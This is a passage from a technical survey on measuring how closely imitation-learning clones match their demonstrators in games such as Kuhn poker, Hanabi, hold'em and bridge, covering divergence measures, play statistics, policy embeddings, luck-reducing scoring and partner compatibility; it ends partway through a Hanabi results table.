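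Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the corresponding result for whole trajectories. If the demonstrator's entropy is finite, the difference in log loss between a learner and the policy of its type with the lowest log loss equals the difference between their trajectory KL divergences from the demonstrator. The lowest divergence is still above zero if no policy of that type can reproduce the demonstrator.

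Rare actions can distort log loss. A learner that never bluffs gets an infinite log loss if the records contain a single bluff. Evaluators can avoid this by giving every action some minimum probability, but the score then depends on the minimum they choose. This learner's log loss on jacks is 1.54 with a minimum of 1% and 2.30 with a minimum of 0.1%, even though an opponent would need hundreds of hands to notice the difference between the two policies. A small test can also make the learner look too good. If the records contain only ten jacks, there is a 2% chance that the demonstrator bluffs with none of them, which gives the learner that never bluffs a log loss of 0, the best possible score.

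Estimating the entropy in order to subtract it requires seeing the same situation many times. The IRC records allow this only before the flop, and even there a pool of players who each follow a different fixed rule will look like one player who randomises. Later in the hand, a single observed action could come from a player who always takes it or from one who takes it a third of the time. Comparing similar situations doesn't resolve this, because a player who raises with 9♥8♥ and calls with 9♣8♣ may be randomising or following a rule about suits.

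Robotics has the same problem with camera images, which never repeat exactly. Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, solved it by querying the demonstrator again. Their demonstrator is a program that plans how a simulated arm should unload boxes from a truck. It shuffles the possible grasps, so two queries from the same state can produce plans for different boxes.

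One study took 576 states from the demonstrator's runs on test problems and requested 200 plans from the demonstrator at each. It kept only the 507 states where all 200 requests succeeded, and split each state's plans into two sets of 100. It measured the Wasserstein distance from the first set to 100 plans drawn from the learner, then from the first set to the second. The second distance is what a perfect copy of the demonstrator would score. It is above zero because two finite samples from the same policy differ.

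The same procedure would work for the jack in Kuhn poker. Two sets of 100 decisions by the demonstrator would differ in betting frequency by about 0.05 on average. A learner that bets 40% of the time would score about 0.08. Without the second set, someone might mistake the whole 0.08 for error, when most of it is sampling noise.

Compared with this reference, Chew Chia and colleagues found that a learner trained in the usual way, with one recorded plan per observation, had lost most of the demonstrator's variety. In one illustrated case, all ten plans sampled from this learner approached the same box, while a learner trained on ten plans per observation reached three of the four grasps. In a simpler artificial task, learners trained on one action per observation matched the demonstrator only with 100,000 recorded actions, when actions from neighbouring observations could substitute for repeated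 actions at the same observation.

Repeated queries suit demonstrators that are programs, such as poker solvers or the hidden programs in RevengeBench. They would work badly with a human professional, who would soon recognise the repeated hand. The selection of states also affects the measurement, because dropping the 69 states where at least one request failed probably removed harder ones.

### Whose games supply the test positions

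Forward and reverse KL require different tests. Forward KL averages over situations from the demonstrator's games, which are already recorded. RevengeBench likewise takes its test positions from the hidden program's games. Reverse KL averages over situations from the learner's games, so the tester has to find out what the demonstrator would have done in them.

In *Of Moments and Matching*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) sort imitation methods by these requirements and prove how badly each can perform. In the table, *T* is the number of decisions in a game, ε is the remaining matching error per decision, and *H* is roughly the number of decisions the demonstrator would need to recover from any mistake. The last column gives the order of growth of the worst-case value gap.

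| What is compared | Needs the learner's games? | Needs to query the demonstrator? | Value gap at most of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in the demonstrator's games | No | No | ε*T*² |
| Visits to states and actions | Yes | No | ε*T* |
| Actions in the learner's games | Yes | Yes | ε*HT* |

The easiest test to run gives the weakest guarantee. Comparing visits gives the strongest, but in poker it has the same coverage problem that made the grid fail.

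Testing several learners on one shared set of games can also rank them wrongly. Suppose a certain position arises in 30% of learner X's games but only 1% of learner Y's. Y has a local KL from the demonstrator of 5 nats at that position and matches the demonstrator exactly everywhere else. Y's divergence over its own games is therefore 0.05 nats. If X's divergence over its own games is 0.5 nats, Y is the better copy. But if both are tested on X's games, Y's divergence is 1.5 nats, three times X's.

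Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, prove that common training methods can fail in this way. In their construction, a method that starts from the worse of two policies keeps collecting games in which the better one looks bad, so it never switches. They correct this by multiplying each loss by a weight, which is the candidate's chance of reaching the position divided by the chance under the policy that played the game, capped at 1. In the example the weight is 1/30, which brings Y's 1.5 back to 0.05. The weight is easy to compute because the other factors cancel again, leaving only the two policies' action probabilities up to that point.

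### Why errors compound

When a learner makes a mistake in its own games, it then has to play from the resulting position. Suppose a game has 40 decisions, each worth up to one point, and the learner has a 1% chance of a mistake at each decision in the demonstrator's games. If a mistake forfeits the points for that decision and all later ones, a mistake at the first decision loses up to 40 points and one at the last loses up to 1. The expected loss is at most 0.01 × (40 + 39 + … + 1), or 8.2 points. Doubling the length to 80 decisions raises this bound to 32.4, nearly four times as much. If the learner could recover immediately from every mistake, the expected loss would be at most 0.4 points in the shorter game and 0.8 in the longer one.

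Ross and Bagnell proved the quadratic bound in 2010 and showed that some tasks with only three states reach it. Belkhale and colleagues derive a similar bound on the drift between the states the two policies visit. It uses the reverse KL at each decision in the learner's games, weighted by the number of decisions remaining. In a 40-decision game, a difference at the first decision counts 40 times as much as the same difference at the last.

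In a single poker hand, the learner's mistakes have few chances to lead it into situations the demonstrator seldom faced, because the hand has few decisions and the next deal starts afresh. In a tournament the chips carry over, so one bad call can leave the learner with a stack size the demonstrator seldom had.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of the difficulty behaviour cloning seems to have with long tasks comes from counting errors per decision. Researchers had long taken the quadratic bound to mean that the difficulty was inherent. The paper instead uses the chance that learner and demonstrator disagree at least once in a game. Suppose the demonstrator plays while the learner names the move it would make at each turn. Until they first disagree, the game is the same as if the learner were playing. The chance of finishing a game without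 disagreement is therefore the same whichever of them plays, so an error rate per game measured on the demonstrator's games also holds for the learner's, with no extra factor for length. The value gap is at most this chance of disagreement times *R*, the range of possible total results.

Foster and colleagues prove that training with log loss limits the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the demonstrator's distributions over whole games. If the demonstrator never randomises, the value gap is at most 4*R* times that distance. The distance shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of recorded games and doesn't grow with their length, if the learner uses one set of parameters throughout and can represent the demonstrator exactly. In experiments with a simulated walker and the Atari game BeamRider, longer episodes did not make the clones worse relative to the demonstrator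 when total reward was put on a common scale.

The argument is weaker when the demonstrator randomises, because even a perfect copy will often choose a different action during a game. The guarantee then includes a term that shrinks more slowly, as the inverse square root of the number of games. The size of this term depends on how much the demonstrator's random choices affect the expected result.

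An equilibrium demonstrator mixes only actions of equal value, as it does when holding the J in Kuhn poker. The slower term is then zero, so randomising does not weaken the guarantee. This holds only against the equilibrium opponent, because against a different opponent one action can be better than another.

In 2026, Xu and colleagues extended the theory to learners that cannot represent the demonstrator exactly. They showed that a policy trained with log loss has a forward trajectory KL at most slightly above the lowest its type of policy can achieve, plus a term that shrinks with more records. Only the second term grows with the length of the game. Earlier work using squared Hellinger distance had found that practical algorithms can miss the best available policy by a factor that grows with game length, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the choice of distance. Their proof requires the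 learner to give reasonable probability to everything the demonstrator does, so it does not cover the learner that never bluffs.

For reverse KL, Liu and colleagues find that learning from the demonstrator's own games can be as efficient as playing new games and querying the demonstrator. This requires that no candidate learner be vastly more likely than the demonstrator to produce any given game. It also requires the demonstrator's probability for each recorded action, which a poker solver can supply but a hand history does not include. Querying the demonstrator only about actions the learner chose can be much less informative. If the learner always checks, it can learn how often the demonstrator checks, but not which of the many possible bets the demonstrator makes the rest of the time.

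## Statistics of play and learned representations of policies

Human players cannot report their own action probabilities, and the same situation seldom appears twice in their records. Counting how often they do something across all situations avoids both problems. If a poker player enters a quarter of all pots, 1,000 hands are enough to estimate that share to within about three percentage points, even if no two hands are alike. The learner's share can be estimated from simulated games and compared directly with the player's.

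### Two statistics for Hanabi

In *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi*, Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020) wanted a varied set of programs for testing how well a Hanabi player adapts to unfamiliar partners. They described each program by two statistics, both between 0 and 1.

*Information per play* measures how much players know about the cards they play. Each card has a colour and a rank, and a hint reveals one or the other. The measure is the average number of these two attributes (0, 1 or 2) that a player knew about each card they played, divided by 2. *Communicativeness* is the fraction of turns with an available hint token on which a player gives a hint. Each hint uses up a token from a shared supply, and each discard restores one.

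For example, a player might spend 33 turns in a game on 12 hints, 10 plays and 11 discards. If the player knew both the colour and the rank of two of the played cards, only one of these for five cards, and neither for three, they knew 9 of the 20 attributes, so information per play is 9/20 = 0.45. If a hint token was available on 25 of the turns, communicativeness is 12/25 = 0.48.

Beginners usually play only cards they know completely, so their information per play is near 1. Experienced players also act on what a hint implies. In a finesse, someone can play a 1 without having received a hint about it. *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019), an earlier version of the work, instead used the average probability, from the player's point of view, that a card they played would fit. A partner can calculate information per play from public information, but not this probability,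 which depends on the cards the player can see in other hands.

Both statistics leave out a lot. Canaan and colleagues point out that communicativeness doesn't depend on which hint a player gives, and that information per play measures what players know when they play a card but not whether they choose to play one.

### Checking copies of human Hanabi players

*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) used both statistics to check "human proxies", programs meant to copy human players and replace them as test partners. The data were 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live, where players follow a shared collection of conventions.

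Dizdarević and colleagues first trained clones on the records. The clones were fragile, and the three-player ones lost all their lives in about 71% of games. The team therefore trained the clones further through self-play for points, with a penalty on the KL divergence from the original clone. The table gives the results for the four finished proxies. Agreement and log loss come from human games held out of training, and the other two columns come from 50,000 self-play games.

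| | Action agreement | Log loss | Information per play | Communicativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, two players | | | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Proxy 1 | 63% | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Proxy 2 | 63% | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Humans, three players | | | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Proxy 3 | 43% | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Proxy 4 | 44% | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

The original clones agreed with the humans slightly more often, 67% of the time with two players and 51% with three. Dizdarević and colleagues also report a top-2 accuracy of 82% for both two-player proxies.

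They call the last two columns "nearly identical" for humans and proxies and take this as a sign of similar strategy. The numbers are close, but Proxy 3, which plays the three-player game, has exactly the same figures as the two-player humans. Either a gap of 0.02 matters and this proxy is a slightly inaccurate copy of the three-player humans, or it doesn't and the statistics barely distinguish two games that call for different techniques (a finesse needs three players).

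The rules of Hanabi also tend to make communicativeness similar across teams. A two-player game has 50 cards. Ten start in the players' hands, and every play or discard draws one of the other 40. The human games lasted 65.7 turns on average, which leaves about 25 turns for hints. Any team that gets through the deck in the same number of turns will give about as many hints, whatever its hints mean. The best program in *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* came from an evolutionary search that used no human games, and its communicativeness was between 0.45 and 0.50, a range that includes the human figure of 0.47.

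A separate two-player experiment shows what held-out games can reveal. Dizdarević and colleagues trained a single clone further with eight different weights on the penalty. The clone itself had 67.4% agreement and a log loss of 0.47. With a weight of 0.13, agreement was 60.5% and log loss 0.63. With no penalty at all, agreement fell to 32.7% and log loss rose to 7.39. This last policy still played well with copies of itself, scoring at least 13 points out of 25 in each of 5,000 games, but it coordinated badly with the clone. It had developed its own conventions. (With the training settings used for the proxies, removing the penalty wrecked even play between copies.)

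The experiment does not include the two Hanabi statistics for the policy without a penalty. Measuring them there would have been their most useful test, because a policy that gives hints in a private code could easily give hints as often as people do.

Dizdarević and colleagues also went through one proxy game move by move and judged that 58 of the 66 moves followed the human conventions. Three of the eight failures were the same mistake. A hint had indicated that a player should play a blue 3, but the player instead gave two hints and then discarded a card. Those two hints count towards communicativeness like any others. Checking moves against written conventions catches such errors, but it requires an expert's time and a written record of the demonstrator's conventions.

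### Poker statistics

Poker players keep similar statistics on their opponents. The most common, usually called VPIP ("voluntarily put money in pot"), is the share of hands in which a player puts money in the pot before the flop, not counting forced blinds. Another is the share of hands in which the player raises before the flop (PFR). A player with a VPIP of 25% and a PFR of 20% enters few pots and usually raises, while one with 45% and 5% enters many and mostly calls. For later rounds, players often divide the number of bets and raises by the number of calls to get an "aggression factor".

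None of these statistics requires anyone to see the player's cards, so folded hands count like any others.

Two players can have the same averages even if they enter pots from different seats. A demonstrator might enter 15% of pots when acting early and 35% when acting late, which is sensible because a late player has seen what the others did. A learner that does the reverse has the same VPIP of 25% if both players act early and late equally often. Reporting VPIP by seat would reveal this difference, but it would miss a learner that matches the demonstrator's rate from each seat while playing different cards.

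Kuhn poker shows how much a policy with such a match can lose. The demonstrator below is again the equilibrium first player with *a* = 1/3, and the opponent is the equilibrium second player.

| | Demonstrator | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with a bet holding a J | 1/3 | 1 |
| Opens with a bet holding a Q | 0 | 0 |
| Opens with a bet holding a K | 1 | 1/3 |
| Calls with a Q after a check and a bet | 2/3 | 19/54 |
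| Share of all hands opened with a bet | 4/9 | 4/9 |
| Share of all bets called after a check | 4/9 | 4/9 |

The demonstrator and the learner never call with a jack and always call with a king. They agree on both statistics, and both lose an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. But the demonstrator makes three quarters of its opening bets with a king, while the learner makes three quarters of its own with a jack. A best-responding opponent calls the learner's bets with a queen and wins about 0.38 chips per hand, nearly seven times as much as it wins from the demonstrator.

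A third statistic would distinguish the learner from the demonstrator, because the learner faces a bet in 7/27 of hands and the demonstrator in 9/27. In general, though, a first player's policy has six probabilities, so matching two averages still leaves four of them free. A hold'em policy has trillions, so even a hundred statistics would leave almost all of them undetermined. A clear mismatch in statistics against the same opponents is good evidence of a poor copy, but a match is only weak evidence of a good one.

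### Distances between teammates

Researchers can calculate a distance from the policies themselves or train a network to summarise them, instead of choosing statistics by hand. Much of this work comes from research on whether robots in a team behave differently from each other.

Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, start with a distance between two team members *i* and *j*. The inputs are the two policies and a set of observations collected while the whole team acts. At each observation they compute the Wasserstein distance between the two policies' action distributions, then average the results to get d(*i*, *j*). For a team of *n*, the output is a single number, the average over all pairs:

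SND = 2 / (*n*(*n* − 1)) · Σ d(*i*, *j*), summed over all pairs with *i* < *j*.

If two members of a team of three behave identically and the third is at distance 1.5 from both, the pairwise distances are 0, 1.5 and 1.5, and SND is 1. Adding members who duplicate existing behaviour lowers SND.

In tests with simulated robots moving to assigned goals, SND was high when four robots had four different goals and fell towards zero as more of them shared a goal. The robots earned the same reward in every case, so reward alone would not have shown the difference. With two goals, SND was 1.49 for two robots and 0.81 for eight. The formula would give 0.85 for eight robots in two perfectly uniform groups, so the measure behaved much as intended.

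For a team of one learner and its demonstrator, SND reduces to the distance d between them, which is a reasonable measure of closeness if the demonstrator's action probabilities are available. Comparing the SND of a team of learners with that of a team of demonstrators does not measure closeness, because two learners can differ from each other as much as two demonstrators do while neither learner resembles either demonstrator.

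A team of 500 policies has 124,750 pairs, so the average distance over all pairs is slow to compute. *Graph-SND* (Ray, 2026) averages over only some of the pairs, represented as the edges of a graph. Sampling a random tenth of the pairs cut one calculation for 500 policies from 15.5 seconds to 1.6. In a training run with 100 policies, the sampled average followed the full one throughout. With 495 sampled pairs, the paper's error bound is about 6% of the largest possible distance, with 95% probability.

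The graph can also be fixed, for example by linking only robots that communicate. As Ray notes, the score can then be zero even though team members differ, if those who differ aren't linked. Comparing only linked pairs doesn't help with one learner and one demonstrator, who form a single pair, but it could help measure how varied a large pool of demonstrators is.

Wasserstein distance requires a measure of how far apart two actions are, and the actions' numbers do not provide one. Hu, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Policy Distance for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with five actions and three players, where the first player always chooses action 1, the second action 4 and the third action 5. If the action numbers are used, the distance is 3 between the first two players and 1 between the last two, although action 5 may be no more similar to action 4 than to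 action 1. Hellinger distance is the same for every pair of players.

An alternative measure, *multi-agent policy distance*, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. The input is an observation and the probabilities a policy gives to each action after that observation. The compressed form is a bell-shaped distribution over a few hidden variables. The distance between two policies is the distance between their compressed forms, summed over observations. The measure also works for players with different sets of actions.

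In one test, 15 simulated players in three colours had to move to the landmark of their own colour. After training on only 100 steps of data, the measure put players of the same colour less than 1.1 apart. Hu and colleagues used it during training to decide which teammates should share a network. If the measure were applied to a copied poker player, nothing in its training would ensure that a small raise ended up closer to a call than to a fold, because the autoencoder learns to reconstruct action probabilities without any data on what the actions lead to.

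### Policy embeddings in poker

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a network produces to represent something, in this case a whole policy. *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of embedding in Kuhn and Leduc poker, mostly using randomly generated policies.

Two of the methods need only records of play. One converts a policy's observations, actions and rewards against random opponents into a list of 128 numbers. It is trained to produce similar lists from two records of the same policy and different lists from records of different policies. The other, an older method by Grover and colleagues, trains the list both to help a network imitate the policy's actions and to tell policies apart. A third method compresses the weights of the policy's own neural network.

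In the table, "payoff" is the reduction in squared error when a simple formula predicts the result of play between two policies from their lists, compared with always guessing the average. "Identification" is how often a simple classifier picks the right policy out of 500 from a new record. Random guessing would be right 0.2% of the time.

| Description of the policy | Payoff, Kuhn | Payoff, Leduc | Identification, Kuhn | Identification, Leduc |
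|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed network weights | −10% | −5% | | |
| Trained to tell policies apart | 47% | 9% | 48% | 58% |
| Trained partly to imitate | 52% | 19% | 26% | 39% |
| All action probabilities | 78% | out of memory | | |

Compressed weights did worse than guessing the average. Of the two methods that use records, one was better at recognising policies and the other at predicting results, so whether two policies have similar embeddings depends on the training objective.

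Recognising a policy also did little to help beat it. For each of 50 new opponents in Leduc, Wang and colleagues used embeddings to choose a counter-policy from a library of 450. The chosen policies won an average of 0.935 per game, not significantly more than the 0.923 won by always using the policy with the best overall record. Choosing the best counter-policy for each opponent would have won 1.899. A learner whose embedding is close to the demonstrator's may therefore have quite different weaknesses.

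The embeddings did capture betting frequency. A classifier could use them to place policies in one of five groups by how often they bet or raised, with up to 80% accuracy in Kuhn and 56% in Leduc. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to betting frequency almost completely describing a Kuhn policy. That claim is too strong, because the two first players had the same opening frequency but very different losses. Predicting the frequency from the embedding doesn't show how much of the policy one could recover from the frequency.

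These embeddings were designed to describe opponents and populations of policies, not to measure how closely a learned policy matches its demonstrator. Because the two methods that use records don't need the policy's probabilities, one could apply them to a human demonstrator and test whether a classifier confuses the learner's games with the human's.

### Pools of players

The human figures for Hanabi, like many of the records in earlier sections, are averages over a whole community and may not match how any one member plays. If two Kuhn players contribute equally many hands to a pool, and one always opens with a bet on a J while the other never does, a clone trained on the pooled hands bets a J half the time. It reproduces the pool's betting frequency exactly and has the lowest log loss possible for a policy that treats each hand separately, but its total variation distance from each player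 is 1/2.

The difference is obvious over several hands. In any ten hands with a J, each player in the pool bets all ten or none, but the clone does so with probability 1/512. A learner that remembers earlier hands could avoid the problem, because a single opening decision with a J shows which of the two players it should copy.

If the records name the players, researchers can clone each player separately, but each clone then has less data. *Team of Rivals* (Shapira, Rom and colleagues, 2026) used 10,000 hands of six-player no-limit hold'em between human experts and the program Pluribus, for which the records show all the cards. Eight humans had played enough hands to be cloned, about 4,200 each on average. Training a separate network on each player's hands gave poor results, so Shapira and colleagues first trained one network on everyone's hands and then adjusted only its final layer for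 each player.

The eight clones matched their own players' choice of fold, call or raise between 80% and 87% of the time. For one player, they broke the result down by action:

| What the player did | Decisions | Clone did the same |
|---|---|---|
| Fold | 571 | 98.1% |
| Call | 305 | 81.3% |
| Raise | 190 | 64.7% |

The clone is weakest on raises, which are important here because when Shapira and colleagues gave all eight clones the same situations, the clones differed most over whether to call or raise and hardly at all over folding. Running each clone on the other seven players' decisions as well would test individual style better than overall agreement does. If the clone of player 3 predicts player 5 just as accurately as player 3, it has learned how experts play in general. The clone with the highest agreement, 86.8%, was not the most successful in play, and it may just have copied the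 most predictable player.

If each player's records are kept separate, an evaluator can measure the learner's distance from each player instead of from the average. The clone that bets half its Js is at distance 1/2 from both players in the pool, while a good copy of one player is at distance 0 from that player and 1 from the other.

When game records don't name the players, the first step is to work out which games were played in a similar way. Lei, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Strategy Representation for Imitation Learning in Multi-Agent Games*, give each recorded game its own short list of numbers, which stays the same throughout the game. A network predicts each action from the situation, the game so far and this list. The lists start out random, and training adjusts them along with the network, so games played in a similar way tend to get similar lists. The network treats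 the opponent's moves as part of the situation, which helps keep the opponent's style out of the list.

Lei and colleagues tested the method on limit hold'em games between seven programs: two experts, three of middling skill and two novices. The lists formed separate clusters in order of skill, although the method had no information about who had played which game. They then used the lists to discard games by weaker players before cloning. One filter used the results of 5% of the games to estimate how badly each style tended to lose. A clone trained on all the games lost an average of 1.26 chips per game to its toughest opponent among the seven, while one trained on the filtered games won 0.66.

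A second filter, which did not use game results, discarded the games whose players seemed to randomise most. It also worked well in hold'em, where the clone won 0.53. But Lei and colleagues themselves object to treating randomness as a sign of weakness, since completely random play is an equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors. In Kuhn poker, the filter would select the player who never bluffs with a J over the less exploitable demonstrator with *a* = 1/3.

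These filters select players worth copying. An evaluator judging a copy of one particular player would use only the clusters, which are harder to find when players are equally skilled and differ only in style. The method also assumes that a player's strategy stays the same throughout a recorded game. Longer games provide more decisions to analyze, but they also give the player more time to adapt to the opponent.

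## Comparing results: scores, partners and opponents

In Kuhn poker, a learner can match two of the demonstrator's betting statistics and still lose nearly seven times as much to a good opponent. Evaluators can also compare results directly. To measure the value gap, they give the learner the demonstrator's seat against the same opponents:

value gap = V(demonstrator, opponents) − V(learner, opponents),

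where V is a policy's average result against those opponents. The gap is positive if the demonstrator does better.

Testing the demonstrator and the learner against the same opponents is difficult, and Silue and colleagues, for example, did not do so in their DQN matches. A human demonstrator's average score can be calculated from old game records, but the people in those games are rarely available to play the learner. In practice, the demonstrator and the learner usually both have to play new games against the same program.

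### How many hands it takes

In *AIVAT*, Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) simulated a million hands of two-player no-limit hold'em, where each player started with 100 big blinds, and reported a standard deviation of 26 chips, or 13 big blinds, per hand. A sizeable lead is only 0.05 big blinds per hand, so luck in a single hand is hundreds of times larger than the difference an evaluator is looking for.

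To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of Δ at the usual 5% significance level, the demonstrator and the learner must each play about

*n* = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / Δ²

hands, where σ is the standard deviation per hand. The factor of 2 is there because both averages are uncertain. The last column below uses AIVAT, a method for removing luck that cut the standard deviation to 8.1 chips in the same simulation.

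| Gap, in thousandths of a big blind per hand | Hands each, counting chips | Hands each, with AIVAT |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 264,000 | 26,000 |
| 50 | 1.06 million | 103,000 |
| 10 | 26 million | 2.6 million |

Four professionals took seven days to play 80,000 hands against the program Claudico. At that pace, a million hands would take three months. Claudico lost by just over 90 thousandths of a big blind per hand, which professionals consider a huge margin, but the result was on the edge of statistical significance. With a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand, the standard error over 80,000 hands is 46 thousandths of a big blind, so the loss was about two standard errors.

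A short test can therefore make a bad copy look like a good one. If the demonstrator and the learner play 10,000 hands each, the margin of error on the difference between their average scores is about 360 thousandths of a big blind per hand, nearly half the 750 that a player would lose by folding every hand.

### Removing luck from the results

AIVAT estimates how much each lucky or unlucky event changed a player's prospects, then subtracts that change from the result. Suppose the Kuhn demonstrator with *a* = 1/3 plays first against the equilibrium second player. The demonstrator gets a Q and the opponent a K. The demonstrator checks, the opponent bets, and the demonstrator calls and loses two chips.

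| Event | Average result before it | Average result after it | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deal | −1/18 | −5/3 | +29/18 |
| The call (probability 2/3) | −5/3 | −2 | +1/3 |

The check and the bet need no correction because both players always make those moves with these cards. Adding the two corrections to the loss of 2 gives exactly −1/18, the demonstrator's true average. Every other hand would give the same number, so one hand would be enough to find that average.

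Real poker falls short of this because the evaluator has to estimate the averages and seldom knows both players' policies. Bad estimates remove less of the luck, but they do not bias the result. The "before" figure is always the average of the possible "after" figures, weighted by their known probabilities, so the corrections average zero. AIVAT also averages over the other private cards that the player with the known policy could have held, which is valid because the opponent cannot see those cards and would have acted the same way.

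Burch and colleagues knew only one player's policy and used crude estimates, but still needed only about a tenth as many hands. A newer implementation used in *PokerSkill* (2026) reduces the variance about thirtyfold, so 5,000 hands are as precise as 150,000 without it.

A human demonstrator's policy is unknown, but the method still works if the opponent is a program whose probabilities are available. Without either policy, the evaluator can correct only for the cards, which may help very little. In its 10,000 hands against professionals, Pluribus lost 70 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 88. Its designers, who knew its probabilities, used AIVAT and estimated a win of 48, with a standard error of 25. Without those probabilities, Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, applied an older method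 that corrects only for the cards and got a standard error of 85.

Kim and Sandholm also show how these corrections can be abused. By fitting the estimates to the same hands they were evaluating, they made all 14 players appear to win over 2,000 thousandths per hand, which is impossible when one player's win is another's loss. Using other fits, they could "prove" that any given player had won or had lost. An evaluator could make a value gap disappear in the same way, so they recommend choosing the estimates before looking at the data.

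### Equal results from different policies

Two policies can have exactly the same expected score and still play differently. The Kuhn equilibria with *a* = 0 and *a* = 1/3 both earn −1/18 against the equilibrium second player, but the total variation distance between their opening moves is 1/3 with a J, 0 with a Q and 1 with a K, an average of 4/9.

This difference matters to someone who wants to predict the demonstrator. If the demonstrator uses *a* = 1/3 and the learner *a* = 0, the learner's prediction for a K is wrong every time. The learner would also be a poor impersonator, because it never opens with a bet. The demonstrator opens five hands in a row with a check only 5% of the time, so an observer would have good reason to be suspicious after five hands.

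Someone who only wants a player that is hard to beat can ignore the difference, since both policies have an exploitability of zero. But their scores can differ against a weak opponent. Suppose the second player calls every bet, even with a J, and otherwise keeps to the equilibrium. The demonstrator wins 1/9 of a chip per hand, because its bets with a K always win two chips. The learner never bets first, so it never profits from the bad calls and still loses 1/18 of a chip per hand.

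An experiment with Leduc poker shows how misleading a match against one opponent can be. In *Imitation Learning of Correlated Policies in Stackelberg Games*, Wang, Hsieh and Peng (2025) wanted copies that kept the demonstrators' relative strength, and judged them by win rate. The strong demonstrator was a fully trained program, and the weak one was a half-trained version. The weak program always played first and won 26% of games. Each of three imitation methods was used to train copies of both players from 5,000 games. The table gives the first player's win rate, averaged over five training runs with 200 test games each.

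| Method | Weak copy against strong demonstrator | Weak demonstrator against strong copy | Weak copy against strong copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| iMA-GAIL | 26.0% | 37.9% | 100% |
| iMA-CoDAIL | 23.2% | 78.5% | 68.0% |
| LSDN | 20.4% | 26.5% | 31.8% |

iMA-GAIL is a version of adversarial imitation for players who take turns. In the first column, its weak copy looks almost perfect and the copy made by LSDN, the method Wang and colleagues propose, looks worst. But the other two columns both use the strong copy as the opponent. Against iMA-GAIL's strong copy, the weak demonstrator wins 38% of games and the weak copy wins all of them. The same pair of policies therefore has a gap of almost nothing against one opponent and 62 percentage points against another.

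The match in the first column is also less exact than it looks. The five training runs had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so runs that won too often offset runs that won too rarely in the average. Win rates also ignore the size of each win, so two players who both win 26% of games can finish with very different amounts of money.

### Why partners are a harder test

In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, such as Kuhn poker, equilibrium policies are interchangeable. This isn't guaranteed when the players are partners. Suppose one player sees a red or black card and can show a partner one or two fingers, and the partner must name the colour. One pair uses one finger for red, and another pair uses one finger for black. Both pairs always name the right colour, but if they swap partners, every answer is wrong.

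Bridge bidding has many such codes. Two partnerships compete, and each player holds 13 hidden cards. The players take turns bidding, or offering to win a certain number of tricks, and the last bid sets the target. Low bids are often messages about the bidder's cards, and different partnerships use incompatible systems.

In *Human-Agent Cooperation in Bridge Bidding*, Lockhart, Burch and colleagues (2020) trained a clone of WBridge5, a program that had won the world computer championship six times. The clone learned from a public set of a million deals and predicted 93.9% of WBridge5's actions in held-out deals.

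To test compatibility, they first had four copies of WBridge5 bid a deal. Then they put the clone in each of the four seats in turn, with WBridge5 in the other three, and measured how the score changed. If S is the score of the North–South partnership, with the players listed as North, East, South and West, *w* for WBridge5 and *a* for the clone, the clone's result on a deal is

IMP(S(*awww*) − S(*wwww*)) − IMP(S(*waww*) − S(*wwww*)) + IMP(S(*wwaw*) − S(*wwww*)) − IMP(S(*wwwa*) − S(*wwww*)).

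IMP converts a score difference to international match points, a tournament scale that compresses large differences. The minus signs appear because the clone's side gains when North–South lose. Lockhart and colleagues scored the final bids as if the cards were then played perfectly, so only the bidding counted.

A perfect copy would average zero. The clone averaged −0.12 IMPs per deal over 10,000 deals, with a standard error of 0.05. The loss is small but probably real. If a player makes three calls per deal, 93.9% agreement means the clone departs from WBridge5 at least once in about 17% of deals. The loss of 0.12 IMPs is the total for four seats, so the clone loses less than 0.2 IMPs per seat, on average, in the deals where it departs.

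The loss is more likely to come from ordinary bidding mistakes than from misunderstood messages. In a second test, two clones played as partners against two copies of WBridge5, then swapped seats and bid the same deal again. The clones lost 0.11 IMPs per deal, with a standard error of 0.04. Clones filled four seats across the two rounds, as in the first test, so the two losses are roughly comparable. If the clone had learned its own version of the bidding code, it should have done better with a partner who shared it.

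Lockhart and colleagues then improved the clone by having it search for better bids while assuming that its partner would bid like WBridge5. The best version scored +0.48 in the compatibility test. It was a better partner for WBridge5 than another WBridge5 was, so it was no longer an exact copy. Another version, trained to partner itself, scored +0.85 with a copy of itself but only +0.12 with WBridge5.

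A version without the final search was also tested as a human expert's partner. It beat WBridge5 in that role by 0.97 IMPs per deal, but the test had only 32 deals and a standard error of 0.76. The same margin would have needed about 75 deals to reach the usual significance level.

### Partners in Hanabi

Mismatched conventions lower scores much more in Hanabi. In *On-the-fly Strategy Adaptation for ad-hoc Agent Coordination*, Zand, Parker-Holder and Roberts (2022) paired seven programs in two-player games and averaged the scores over 1,000 games. Some programs had learned by playing with copies of themselves, while others followed hand-written rules. The maximum score is 25. The last column gives two figures, one for each order of the players.

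| Pair | First with its own copy | Second with its own copy | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two training runs of MAPPO | 24.0 | 23.4 | 15.2 and 16.4 |
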